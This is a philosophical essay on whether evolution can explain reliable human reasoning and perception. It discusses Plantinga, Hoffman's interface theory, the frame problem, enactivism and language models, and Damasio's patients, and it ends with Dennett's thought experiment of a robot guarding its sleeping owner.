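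Nagel thought that many people avoid such questions because a mind suited to understanding the universe looks like something a god arranged. He told his fellow atheists that a basic connection between minds and the world need not worry them any more than a basic law of physics does. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher and a Christian, disagreed and thought atheists should be very worried.

### Plantinga's argument

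In 1881 Darwin wrote in a letter that he had a "horrid doubt" about whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals were trustworthy. He was discussing his conviction that the universe was not the result of chance, and he didn't extend the doubt to science. Plantinga extended it to everything in 1993. His argument uses three statements:

- N is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God.
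- E is the claim that human beings evolved as current evolutionary theory describes.
- R is the claim that human faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they produce are true.

He asks for P(R | N and E), the probability that our faculties are reliable given naturalism and evolution. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Selection favours behaviour that helps creatures survive and reproduce, whatever they believe.
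2. Given N and E, the truth of a belief either makes no difference to behaviour or makes a difference that does not reliably favour true beliefs.
3. So P(R | N and E) is low, or at best nobody can tell what it is.
4. Someone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to doubt R.
5. A reason to doubt R is a reason to doubt every belief that one's faculties produce, including N and E.
6. So nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both N and E.

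Plantinga supports the second step by considering four possibilities. Beliefs might not affect behaviour at all. They might affect it only as physical events in the brain, so that what they are about makes no difference, just as a soprano's high note can shatter a glass whatever the words mean. They might affect behaviour through what they are about, but make it worse. Or they might affect it in that way and make it better. If we call these possibilities C₁ to C₄, the probability of R is an average over them, weighted by how likely each one is:

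$$P(R \mid N \& E) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} P(C_i \mid N \& E) \times P(R \mid N \& E \& C_i)$$

In an invented example, the first three possibilities have a combined probability of 0.6, and our faculties have a 0.1 chance of being reliable if one of them holds. The fourth has a probability of 0.4, and our faculties have a 0.5 chance of being reliable if it holds. The overall probability that our faculties are reliable is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.26.

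Most naturalists would assign nearly all the probability to the fourth possibility and think our beliefs very likely to be reliable in that case. Plantinga replies with the example of Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a tiger. Paul would like to be eaten, but he thinks this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he runs away to look for a better one. Or he thinks the tiger is a cuddly pet, and that the way to stroke it is to run from it. In each case he survives with false beliefs. Plantinga thinks a believer in God escapes the problem, because a God who made people in his own image would want them to be able to know things.

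The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that there is a plausible history in which selection favoured human minds because most of the beliefs they produced were true and useful. Paul's story shows that a false belief can be as useful as a true one on a single occasion, but the story is hard to extend to a whole life. If Paul thinks tigers are harmless, he may lie down to sleep beside one when he is tired. His desire to be eaten will also kill him if he comes to a cliff with hungry wolves at the bottom, unless he has another lucky false belief about wolves. People combine each belief with many desires, and a true belief is useful with nearly all of them.

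Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober published a more technical reply in 1998. They pointed out that selection can only choose among the variants that occur in a population. Plantinga therefore has to show that creatures whose many errors happen to cancel out were among those variants and would have done as well as creatures with mostly true beliefs, not just describe such a creature. Fitelson and Sober also objected that Plantinga treats human reliability as the same for all subjects, whereas people may be reliable about where the river is and unreliable about how the universe began.

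They also questioned the later steps. People can have good reason to believe that an improbable thing happened. The chance of any particular poker hand is tiny, but a player who looks at the cards knows what they are. Plantinga could answer that the player relies on eyesight, and that a naturalist can't use any faculty to defend the faculties in general. But then believers in God have the same problem, because they also rely on their faculties when they conclude that a truthful God designed them.

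These replies seem to defeat the claim that naturalism and evolution undermine themselves. But Fodor's reply is strongest for beliefs that guided people's behaviour many times a day as they evolved. It gives much less support to beliefs about logic in general, or about anything too small or distant to have affected our ancestors.

### Why a rule that worked for tigers works for everything

Perception explains how people know about tigers, but not how they know that an inference is valid. If Husserl was right that the laws of logic don't depend on human thought, it is puzzling that human thought matches them so well. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter argues that people are reliable about logical truths because they use reliable rules of inference, and that natural selection favored these rules because they gave human ancestors an advantage. He aims to show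 that such an explanation is possible, and leaves the actual history to empirical research.

Deduction is useful because it puts information into a form that people can act on, even though a valid conclusion contains no information that wasn't already in the premises. Schechter gives the example of someone looking for a glass of water who knows that it is either here or over there, and that it isn't here. Those two facts settle where the water is, but the person won't walk over until they draw the conclusion. The word "or" is useful for a similar reason. Someone looking for water will drink from a glass they believe contains water and ignore one they believe contains vodka. If they believe it contains one or the other, they should take a cautious sip.

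A more serious difficulty is that our ancestors needed to reason well about only a few subjects, such as danger, food and shelter, whereas valid rules also work for the geology of Mars. They would work in any possible world, including ones where nobody has ever had to survive. Selection can't have favoured this generality directly, but Schechter replies that it is a by-product. Brains have limited storage and energy, so selection would have favoured rules that needed little of either and were reliable about everyday matters. A rule for eliminating alternatives that applied only to predators, food and shelter would need an extra condition, which the brain would have to store and check, so a rule that applies to every subject is simpler.

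A general ability is sometimes easier to build than a restricted one, so selection can produce it. This is a good explanation of how a mind could know more than survival required. It also explains why the mind's reliability isn't an accident. People reason well about Mars because they use the same rules that gave true conclusions about tigers, not as a side effect of some unrelated trait.

The philosopher Stephen Stich has argued that the most useful way of forming beliefs may not be the most accurate. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass will usually be wrong about predators, but it may live longer than one that waits to make sure. Schechter accepts this but thinks it matters less for deduction, which is slow and applies to any subject. A general rule gains nothing from a bias towards false alarms, because different subjects call for different biases. He suggests that deduction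 was most useful for long-term planning, where people have to combine many pieces of information, mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think.

Schechter also argues that selection may explain why most people reason reliably, but not why a particular person does. Similarly, if someone throws thousands of sets of five dice and keeps only the sets that show five sixes, this explains why all the remaining sets show sixes, but not why a particular set came up that way. This fits with Nagel's point, since people have to examine their argument, not their ancestry, to know whether they have reasoned well.

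Schechter's account assumes that untrained people already have reliable rules. *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning*, a 2012 post, disputes this, arguing that people have to learn deduction and that it developed gradually through culture. Humans' invention of logic doesn't show that they could already reason deductively, just as birds' flight doesn't show that they had fully formed wings before they could fly. Most people fail Wason's card puzzle, which fits this view. Schechter treats such failures as slips in applying reliable rules. He may be right, but if nine people in ten make the same slip, training probably contributes a good deal to the reliability he wants to explain. He allows that cultural evolution may have played a part, and his point about simple rules would apply to learned rules as well as inherited ones.

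### Two frogs that see two colours

Good rules of inference are of little use with false premises, and many of our premises come from the senses. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection has made the senses hide reality from us. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he compares what we see to icons on a computer screen. The icon for a file may be green and rectangular, but the file has no colour or shape. The icon is useful because it lets people work without thinking about voltages.

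The argument depends on the difference between how much of something there is and how good it is for a creature. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate this difference with a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. Suppose saltiness runs from 0 to 100 and all the eggs hatch at 50. The share that hatches falls steadily on either side, to half at 25 or 75 and none at 0 or 100.

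Suppose also that two frogs can each see only two colours. One sees saltiness, so pools with a saltiness below 50 look red to it and pools above 50 look green. The other sees how suitable a pool is for eggs, so pools with a saltiness between 25 and 75 look green to it, and pools that are too fresh or too salty look red.

Each frog has to choose between two pools, and every level of saltiness is equally likely. For the frog that sees saltiness, red and green pools are equally good on average, with 50% of the eggs hatching in each, so its colours don't help. For the frog that sees suitability, 75% hatch in green pools on average and 25% in red ones. It finds at least one green pool three times out of four, so its average is ¾ × 75 + ¼ × 25, or 62.5%. The frog that sees saltiness could do better by moving the boundary between its colours to 25, but it would still average only about 56%. If the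 frogs compete, the one that sees suitability will take over, although it can't tell a pool that is too fresh from one that is too salty.

Hoffman and his colleagues found the same result in computer simulations, and *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* gives a general proof. A strategy that estimates only the expected benefit does consistently better than one that first estimates the state of the world. Hoffman concludes that space, time and physical objects, like colours, are features of the human interface. He accepts that this applies to DNA, which he thinks doesn't exist when nobody perceives it, although something else exists then.

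People have asked Hoffman why he doesn't pick up a rattlesnake if perception is so misleading. He reasonably replies that he takes the snake seriously without taking it literally, just as he wouldn't drag the icon for a valuable file to the bin. Another objection is that the theory of evolution is about organisms and DNA, so he is using biology to refute biology. He answers that he needs only its abstract core of variation, selection and retention, which doesn't refer to physical objects. But he still needs mathematics and logic to get from that core to his conclusion. If selection had made human reasoning as misleading as he thinks it made perception, nobody could trust his theorem. He therefore needs something like the independent confidence in reason that Nagel described.

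### The same frogs with more to do

Hoffman notes that raw beef is good for a hungry cheetah, but not for a well-fed one that wants to mate. So on his own account, a single animal has more than one goal. This is a problem for the example of the frog that sees suitability for eggs, because the frog would have other goals too.

Suppose both frogs also eat fly larvae, which do best in fresh water, and sometimes need salty water to kill a skin fungus. The benefit falls steadily from 100 to 0 as the water gets saltier in the first case, and rises steadily from 0 to 100 in the second. Each frog knows what it is looking for and can choose red or green accordingly, but the colours themselves stay the same. The average benefits are then:

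| Goal | Frog that sees saltiness | Frog that sees suitability for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 50 | 62.5 |
| Eating larvae | 62.5 | 50 |
| Killing fungus | 62.5 | 50 |
| Average | 58.3 | 54.2 |

The frog that sees saltiness now wins if the three goals are equally common. It can look for red pools when it is hungry and green ones when it has the fungus, whereas the other frog's colours don't help it in either case.

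This example favours accurate perception, because two of the goals simply require less salt or more. Berke and colleagues excluded goals of that kind. In their simulations, 1,000 creatures saw the eleven levels of a resource in two colours, initially assigned at random. Each creature made 100 choices, and those that did better had more offspring, with occasional mutations in which level had which colour. The researchers counted a colour scheme as accurate if it divided the scale at a single point, like that of the frog that sees saltiness. Only about 1% of the possible schemes were accurate.

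After 1,500 generations with one goal, an accurate scheme was the most common one in only 8% of the simulations, much as Hoffman would expect. The figure was 12% with five goals, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. The goals were random and often similar, which may partly explain why accuracy needed so many of them to win. In separate simulations with just two goals, accurate schemes won every time if the goals were very different, and 91% of the time if they overlapped by about half. These simulations also used goals with broader peaks, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the variety of goals matters as well as the number.

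The result depends on colours staying the same when goals change. If a pool looked one way to a hungry frog and another way to a frog with eggs to lay, a different misleading scheme could serve each goal. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't work like that. They discuss a well-known claim that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. When later researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpacks, the effect disappeared. Some psychologists still think goals can change what people see.

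An animal with a single goal may also need accurate perception if it has to combine information from different senses. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez bases his counterexample on bark beetles, which choose trees by smell and bark colour. In his model, the strength of a smell ranges from 0 to 1, and the best trees have a smell of 0.2 if their bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light. The beetle's sense of smell sorts trees into four categories without any information about bark colour, which the beetle sees separately.

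Categories designed to pick out good trees of both kinds do badly, because they give a smell of 0.2 and a smell of 0.8 the same label. The beetle will then often choose a light tree with the smell of a good dark one. The best categories of this sort gave an average benefit of 0.44 out of 1. Categories that ranked smells from weak to strong gave 0.66, because the beetle could choose the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. Martínez found that accurate ranking gave more benefit whenever the two ideal smells were more than slightly different. When he gave a creature only one cue and one ideal value, he reproduced Hoffman's result, with 0.67 for the misleading scheme and 0.48 for the accurate one.

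Changes in the environment may have a similar effect. *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) finds that at least partly accurate perception does better once Hoffman's model includes such changes. Together, these results undermine the claim that selection generally favours perception that hides reality. They don't show that human perception is accurate about everything. All the models assume that saltiness or smell really varies in amount, which Hoffman might call another feature of our interface. The accuracy they support can also be very limited, as in a frog that can only tell fresher pools from saltier ones.

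Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* gives a more exact account of how much truth selection favours. It proves that if a creature uses the same perception for many tasks, the best perception keeps two states of the world distinct whenever the difference matters to some task that counts. Other states can look the same without putting the creature at a disadvantage. For example, a frog that only lays eggs can treat saltiness levels of 25 and 75 as the same, but it does worse by treating them that way if it also eats larvae. A creature whose senses have room for only a few categories will keep the most important distinctions. Dalla Riva treats Hoffman's result as the special case with only one task.

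Selection favours perception that is accurate but selective. Humans can't see infrared light, presumably because our ancestors didn't need to. If human knowledge goes beyond what survival requires, the explanation must lie in how people use their senses and rules of inference.

### Is human intelligence general?

In late 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. In February 2026, he developed the argument with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which argues that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we take these to be all the tasks there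 are because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but writing a program that plays far better is no longer difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They also point out that walking across a cluttered room feels easier to people than chess but is harder for machines, so what people find easy is a poor guide to what is simple.

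Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, had replied to the podcast by accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in the sense of Legg and Hutter's formula, means doing well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis agrees that nothing finite can be equally good at everything. To him, general intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains are general in this sense because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and with the right instructions it can do any calculation that any computer can. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, Hassabis also draws the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He finds it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting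 and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone jumbo jets.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, it can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it doesn't contradict what Hassabis said. Someone with enough paper could run a chess program by hand. If the program examined a hundred million positions before each move, and the person took a minute over each position without sleeping, a single move would take about 190 years. Chess at this level is therefore not beyond human understanding in principle, as Hassabis says, even though LeCun is right that no human will ever play it unaided.

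Hassabis's sense of "general" seems more relevant to what people can know. Chess shows that people are slow and have poor memories, but it doesn't reveal a subject that evolution left them unable to understand. People wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, after all. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of learning is best for every possible problem. But many of those problems have no pattern, while the real world is full of patterns. The same habits of looking for them can help a hunter studying tracks and an astronomer studying planets.

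### Paper, symbols and instruments

In 1936 Turing devised his machine by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. The machine's tape corresponds to the paper. A brain by itself has no such tape, and most people can keep only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. Few could multiply 4,738 by 629 in their heads, but a careful ten-year-old can do it on paper with twelve single-digit multiplications and some addition. So Hassabis's claim fits a person with a large supply of paper better than it fits a brain alone.

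Writing also lets people build on reasoning others have done. In the second half of the twentieth century, about a hundred mathematicians classified all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Their proof takes up thousands of pages in hundreds of articles. Yet each part needed only the ordinary ability to see that one step follows from another. Selection had to provide that ability and the capacity to learn a notation, but not a talent for group theory.

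Mathematics can also replace ideas that no longer work. Lorenz was right that everyday notions of space and cause are poor guides to atoms. Yet physicists have a theory that predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, although many of them say they can't picture what its equations describe. People can therefore gain knowledge of a subject even when their inherited way of imagining the world fails there, partly because they can calculate with symbols whose meaning they can't picture. Bergson's comparison of concepts to solid objects gives little reason to expect this ability.

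Instruments can detect differences that our senses miss. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel split sunlight with a prism and measured the temperature of each colour. When he put a thermometer just beyond the red end, where he saw no light, it showed a higher temperature than in any of the colours. He had discovered infrared light, which human eyes did not evolve to see. The thermometer let him detect it by converting its heat into a reading he could see.

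A single instrument might mislead people, just as a sense can, so agreement between very different methods is stronger evidence. By 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin had collected about a dozen ways to estimate the number of molecules in a given quantity of gas. One used the jiggling of tiny grains in water, another the blue of the sky and another radioactivity, and their results roughly agreed. The obvious explanation is that molecules exist and that Perrin had counted them about right.

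Hoffman would disagree. He argues that people agree about what they see because they belong to the same species and have similar interfaces. He also cites a theorem that, whatever structure reality has, perceptions can be perfectly orderly and let people land a spacecraft on Mars, as long as reality has enough possible states. The theorem shows that successful science doesn't logically guarantee a true picture of the world. But shared eyesight explains why everyone sees the same snake much better than it explains why measurements of grains in water and of the sky's colour give the same number. Hoffman's view is still possible, but it makes that match a remarkable coincidence.

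These aids have limits. They still depend on inherited faculties, since someone has to read the thermometer and follow the proof. People can also know that something is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ, but they needed a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Many mathematicians accepted the result but were disappointed that the proof gave them little idea of why it was true. There may also be truths that no human could state, just as no dog could state that there are infinitely many primes, but nobody can give an example because that would require stating one.

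## Does reasoning require needs of one's own?

Anyone who wants to find something out has to decide what to consider. When Herschel measured the heat in each colour of sunlight, he ignored the day of the week, the price of bread and countless other irrelevant facts. The problem of relevance is how to pick out what matters in a situation from indefinitely many facts. People usually solve it without noticing. Some defenders of the dependence claim think people can do so only because they are living creatures with needs, and that a machine without needs could never really do it.

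### A battery and a bomb on a wagon

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrow form of the problem in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. A program has the rules that painting a thing changes its colour and that moving a thing changes its position. It can deduce that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because its rules don't exclude the possibility that moving a thing also changes its colour.

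A programmer can add a rule that moving a thing doesn't change its colour. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program that dealt with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians have more or less solved it by finding ways to express the general assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they have changed.

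Philosophers were more interested in how a thinker knows which changes to look for. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett imagines a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery. Its designers then build a robot that deduces all the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing thousands of things to ignore when the bomb explodes.

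A faster computer might get further down the list of an action's consequences, but it would still need a way to tell which ones are relevant, and that depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that it can now reach the shelf underneath if it is cleaning the cupboard. Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, the problem of when to stop thinking.

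Dennett thought the frame problem was a problem for everyone, not just for AI, because people evidently solve it and nobody could say how. He could make a midnight snack without considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, but he would have changed his plans at once if someone had told him the turkey was poisoned.

### Dreyfus on knives

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people can tell what is relevant because they have bodies and needs. A knife's significance differs between a dinner, an operating theatre and a fight. A program would need a rule for identifying the situation from relevant features, such as plates or surgical masks. But to know that plates were relevant, it would have to recognise some wider situation, which would take more features and another rule. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

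He thought people avoid the regress because they are always already in some situation. Someone who sits down hungry sees the knife as something to eat with. People's situations depend on their purposes, which depend on their bodily needs and on how their culture has taught them to understand those needs. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* quotes his later remark that an approach based on Heidegger doesn't solve the frame problem but "shows why it doesn't occur".

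The regress is a good objection to a program that requires an explicit rule at every stage. But needs alone don't stop the regress. Dennett's first robot had something like a need, since its only job was to look after itself and the battery was its energy supply. That made the battery important but didn't help the robot realise that the bomb would come with it. A hungry person also has to work out which facts bear on getting dinner.

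Dreyfus could answer that a body also brings skills, which let people respond to a situation without consulting rules. This is plausible, but it would mean that much of what he credited to needs comes from practice, and a neural network can also acquire skills through practice. Dreyfus was writing about programs with ready-made rules. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn to be intelligent, though he doubted that learning would be easier to program.

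### Large worlds and small ones

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend this line of thought to all living things. They borrow a distinction from Savage, the statistician whose theorem Cooper used. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has already specified the possible moves and what counts as winning. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and nobody has specified the problem. For example, a shopkeeper whose sales are falling has to decide whether to look into the prices, the window display or the roadworks outside before she can calculate anything.

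Their argument has six steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world, so they have to turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones before they can draw any inferences.
2. To do this, they have to pick out what is relevant.
3. What is relevant to a thing depends on its goals, so a thing that wants nothing can't find anything relevant.
4. Organisms have goals of their own because they must keep producing themselves or die.
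5. An algorithm works in a small world that other people have defined, towards goals that other people have given it, so it never even faces the problem of relevance.
6. No algorithm can fully capture how organisms solve the problem.

Jaeger and his colleagues apply this even to bacteria. A bacterium may find sugar, which attracts it, in the same place as a toxin, which repels it. It responds without thinking, through habits that its ancestors acquired by trial and error over many generations. In more complicated creatures, competing strategies keep adjusting to each other and to the results, and each action creates new opportunities and sometimes new goals.

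The claim that relevance depends on needs is independent of the claim that no algorithm can capture relevance. Someone could accept the first but think that a computer could have needs, or accept the second without accepting the first.

### Is relevance beyond computation?

One of Jaeger and colleagues' arguments for the claim about algorithms is a regress like Dreyfus's. If an algorithm has to solve a problem to find what is relevant, it first has to solve another to work out where to look, and so on. But the same regress would paralyse an organism that had to choose a method for choosing its methods. Organisms escape because at some point they respond, as the bacterium does, in ways that evolution or learning has given them. Computers can escape in the same way. A calculator's circuits carry out the rules of addition without consulting a further rule about how to apply them.

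Another argument is that nobody can list everything that might be relevant, or find a property that all relevant things share. The same is true of chairs, yet programs that have learned from examples recognise them very well. Jaeger and his colleagues would answer that engineers still choose the form of the data in advance, such as a grid of pixels. But human vision also relies on a fixed set of cells in the retina, and people can still see things that nobody has ever listed.

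They also appeal to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it can't prove some true statements. They suggest that if even mathematics can't be completely formalised, it is no surprise that the world can't be either. This is only an analogy. Gödel's theorem is about what a system can prove, not what it can notice, and it gives no reason to think that organisms can do what formal systems can't. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) take seriously the idea that minds are not algorithmic. But they point out that when physicists prove that no procedure could answer some question, the proof is about a mathematical model that involves infinity. Nobody has proved that anything in nature matches such a model.

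The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made the most technical argument, that no algorithm could completely model the closed loop in which a cell's parts produce one another. In 2009, however, Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed such a loop in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for describing computable functions. They allowed that living things might have properties that can't be computed, but Rosen's loop doesn't seem to be one of them.

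Even if no algorithm can capture relevance completely, computers can simulate parts of the process, as Jaeger and colleagues accept. A reasoner doesn't have to notice everything relevant, and people often miss things. Jaeger had already made a more important concession in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*. Of the seven components of general intelligence he lists there, he accepts that reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning can be formalized. He denies that common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ill-defined situations and finding new ways to represent what one knows can be. On this account, an algorithm can draw inferences, but only after someone else has framed the problem. That is still a serious limitation, because nobody can weigh a consideration without noticing it.

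### Can a goal be borrowed?

The claim that relevance depends on goals is more convincing, but the goals may be someone else's. A solicitor defending a man accused of burglary has to work out which facts bear on his case. She may have taken the case because she needs the fee to pay her rent, but whether a broken window is relevant depends on his goal of keeping his freedom.

A better defence is that borrowed goals are always incomplete. People who ask for a cup of tea don't add that it shouldn't contain washing-up liquid, or that making it shouldn't damage the kitchen. Another person can fill in the rest because they have similar needs. But knowing about a need is often enough, even without having it. A cook with no allergies can keep nuts out of a guest's dinner if she knows he is allergic to them. So a machine might be able to fill in the gaps if it learned enough about human needs.

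### Froese's dilemma

Language models now give some evidence on this question. Dreyfus gave the interpretation of ambiguous language as the most striking example of what programmers could not reproduce. One test of common sense asks what "it" refers to in a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Most people see at once that "it" is the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reports that researchers now consider this kind of test obsolete because language models do so well on it.

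The cognitive scientist Tom Froese belongs to the enactive school, which builds on autopoiesis. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he argues that language models present the school with a dilemma. Enactive theorists had long held that the kind of competence with language these models show requires sense-making, which they ascribed only to living things. So either language models make sense of things although they aren't alive, or their competence doesn't require sense-making.

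Froese responds to *The Blind Spot* (2024), in which Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson argue that no AI system comes close to picking out what is relevant. He thinks this claim was persuasive largely because of the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have now overcome the problem of common sense in practice. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson could reply that this competence doesn't require sense-making. But they also hold that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, and Froese thinks this is harder to believe if a system can use language so well without having any.

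He therefore concludes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a technological form of embodiment. He has changed his mind considerably, since *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, took the opposite view.

*The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, by Thompson's former co-author Christoph Durt, suggests a reply that Thompson could use. Durt distinguishes the context in which people use words from the "co-text", the other words around them. A surgeon who asks for a knife has a patient in front of her. A language model has only text, but people wrote that text in real situations, and Durt thinks its patterns make up remarkably well for the missing context. On this view, the model's competence still depends on sense-making, done by the people who wrote the text.

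This is a good reply, and it lets Thompson keep the connection between human thought and experience. But accepting it means accepting that a machine without needs can find what is relevant by learning from creatures that have them. A trainee solicitor likewise learns which facts matter in a burglary case mostly from colleagues and books, and nobody thinks her judgement is less her own.

Other enactive writers question whether models have this competence at all. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that claims about models' language abilities assume that a language is complete and that data can capture all of it. In their view, language is something people do, so no collection of text could contain all of it. This is a good reason to deny that a model does everything people do in conversation. But it has little bearing on the trophy and suitcase example, where the only task is to work out what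 "it" refers to.

Evan Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, describes cognition as bringing forth a world through action, whereas other theories describe it as representing a world that already exists. He cites experiments by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently depending on whether they moved themselves or saw the same changes passively. These experiments support Thompson's view of human perception, but they don't show that a reasoner has to perceive anything in this way.

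Froese's own solution has a drawback. A wrong answer about the trophy doesn't affect whether a language model continues to exist. If the model is still making sense of the sentence, then sense-making no longer requires a stake in one's own survival, and it can't support the claim that only living things reason. It seems simpler to keep the original definition and accept that a system can have this competence without making sense of things itself.

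### What language models lack

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can do many of the things people do with language, but deny that they are autonomous agents. They think an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as an individual, have norms that come from doing so, and be the source of its own actions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the third condition isn't met, because the patient benefits but isn't the one acting.

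A language model doesn't produce or sustain itself, and it is unclear whether the individual would be the trained network, the text that passes through it or the computers underneath. Its norms come from the engineers who choose what the training rewards. The model partly meets the third condition. It needs a prompt to start, but everything it writes becomes part of what it responds to next, and with added memory and tools it can keep working without anyone's help. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". In their view, its work has the structure of purposeful activity because it learned from people who had purposes.

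Models that reason step by step now often reject one of their own steps and try another without a new prompt. It is therefore out of date to argue that a model has no norms of its own because it can find its mistakes only when someone asks. Correcting its own mistakes doesn't give a model needs, but it does suggest that a system can do this without having needs.

Barandiaran and Almendros don't think all norms come from metabolism. When they struggle to write a clear sentence, for example, they aren't trying to stay alive. Like Di Paolo, they attribute goals such as writing clearly to self-sustaining habits, which a machine might also develop.

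They also acknowledge that models easily count as agents by many functionalists' standards, since a model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella. Those who prefer the enactive account of agency can deny that the model is an agent, but they would still have to show that only agents can make such an inference.

### Patients who couldn't decide

Brain damage provides evidence about whether human reasoning needs feeling. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery to remove a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he showed little emotion, and at work he might spend a whole afternoon considering how to sort some documents. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage.

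Another patient had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. He spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, and he said that was fine. He had Hamlet's problem in much the same form as Dennett's third robot. Damasio proposed that bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, normally mark options as good or bad because people have learned to associate the feelings with past outcomes. This lets people dismiss most options without much thought.

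Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and take 100 cards, choosing freely among four decks. Each card from decks A and B wins $100, and each card from C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry losses, which add up to $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B and $250 for every ten from C or D. Players have to discover as they go that ten cards from A or B lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250.

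In 1997 the researchers reported results from ten healthy people and six patients with frontal damage. They measured how much the players sweated and repeatedly stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on. Before they could say what was wrong with the bad decks, the healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from them and began to avoid them. Three healthy players never worked out the game but still chose well. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, and three of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

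Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this account in 2004. They gave healthy people the same game but asked more precise questions, such as how good each deck was and what result to expect from it. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed that they already knew which decks were better. The original questions were probably too vague to reveal this knowledge. So the game doesn't show that feelings guide people to good choices before they know which decks are better.

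Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is that they mainly had difficulty giving up a first impression. The bad decks look attractive at first because their heavy losses come later. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared from the start, and patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people.

Damasio's patients are good evidence that feelings help people stop deliberating and act. They are much weaker evidence that drawing a conclusion requires feeling, because Elliot could work out the likely consequences of his options and three of those who played the card game knew which decks were bad. The patients had living bodies that needed food and could die, so having needs was not enough to make them decide well. They seem to have lost an effective connection between past results and present choices. Engineers can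 build such a connection into a machine. Programs that learn from rewards often keep estimates of how good each option is and use them to dismiss the worst ones.

### A robot and its sleeping owner

Even if a machine can pursue goals, those goals might never really be its own. In the 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep until then in a refrigerated capsule. To keep the capsule powered and protected for about 400 years, the owner decides to put it inside a robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee what the robot will face, so it has to make its own plans. It may have to decide whether to cooperate with robots carrying other sleepers, and it may develop goals that its owner would not have chosen.

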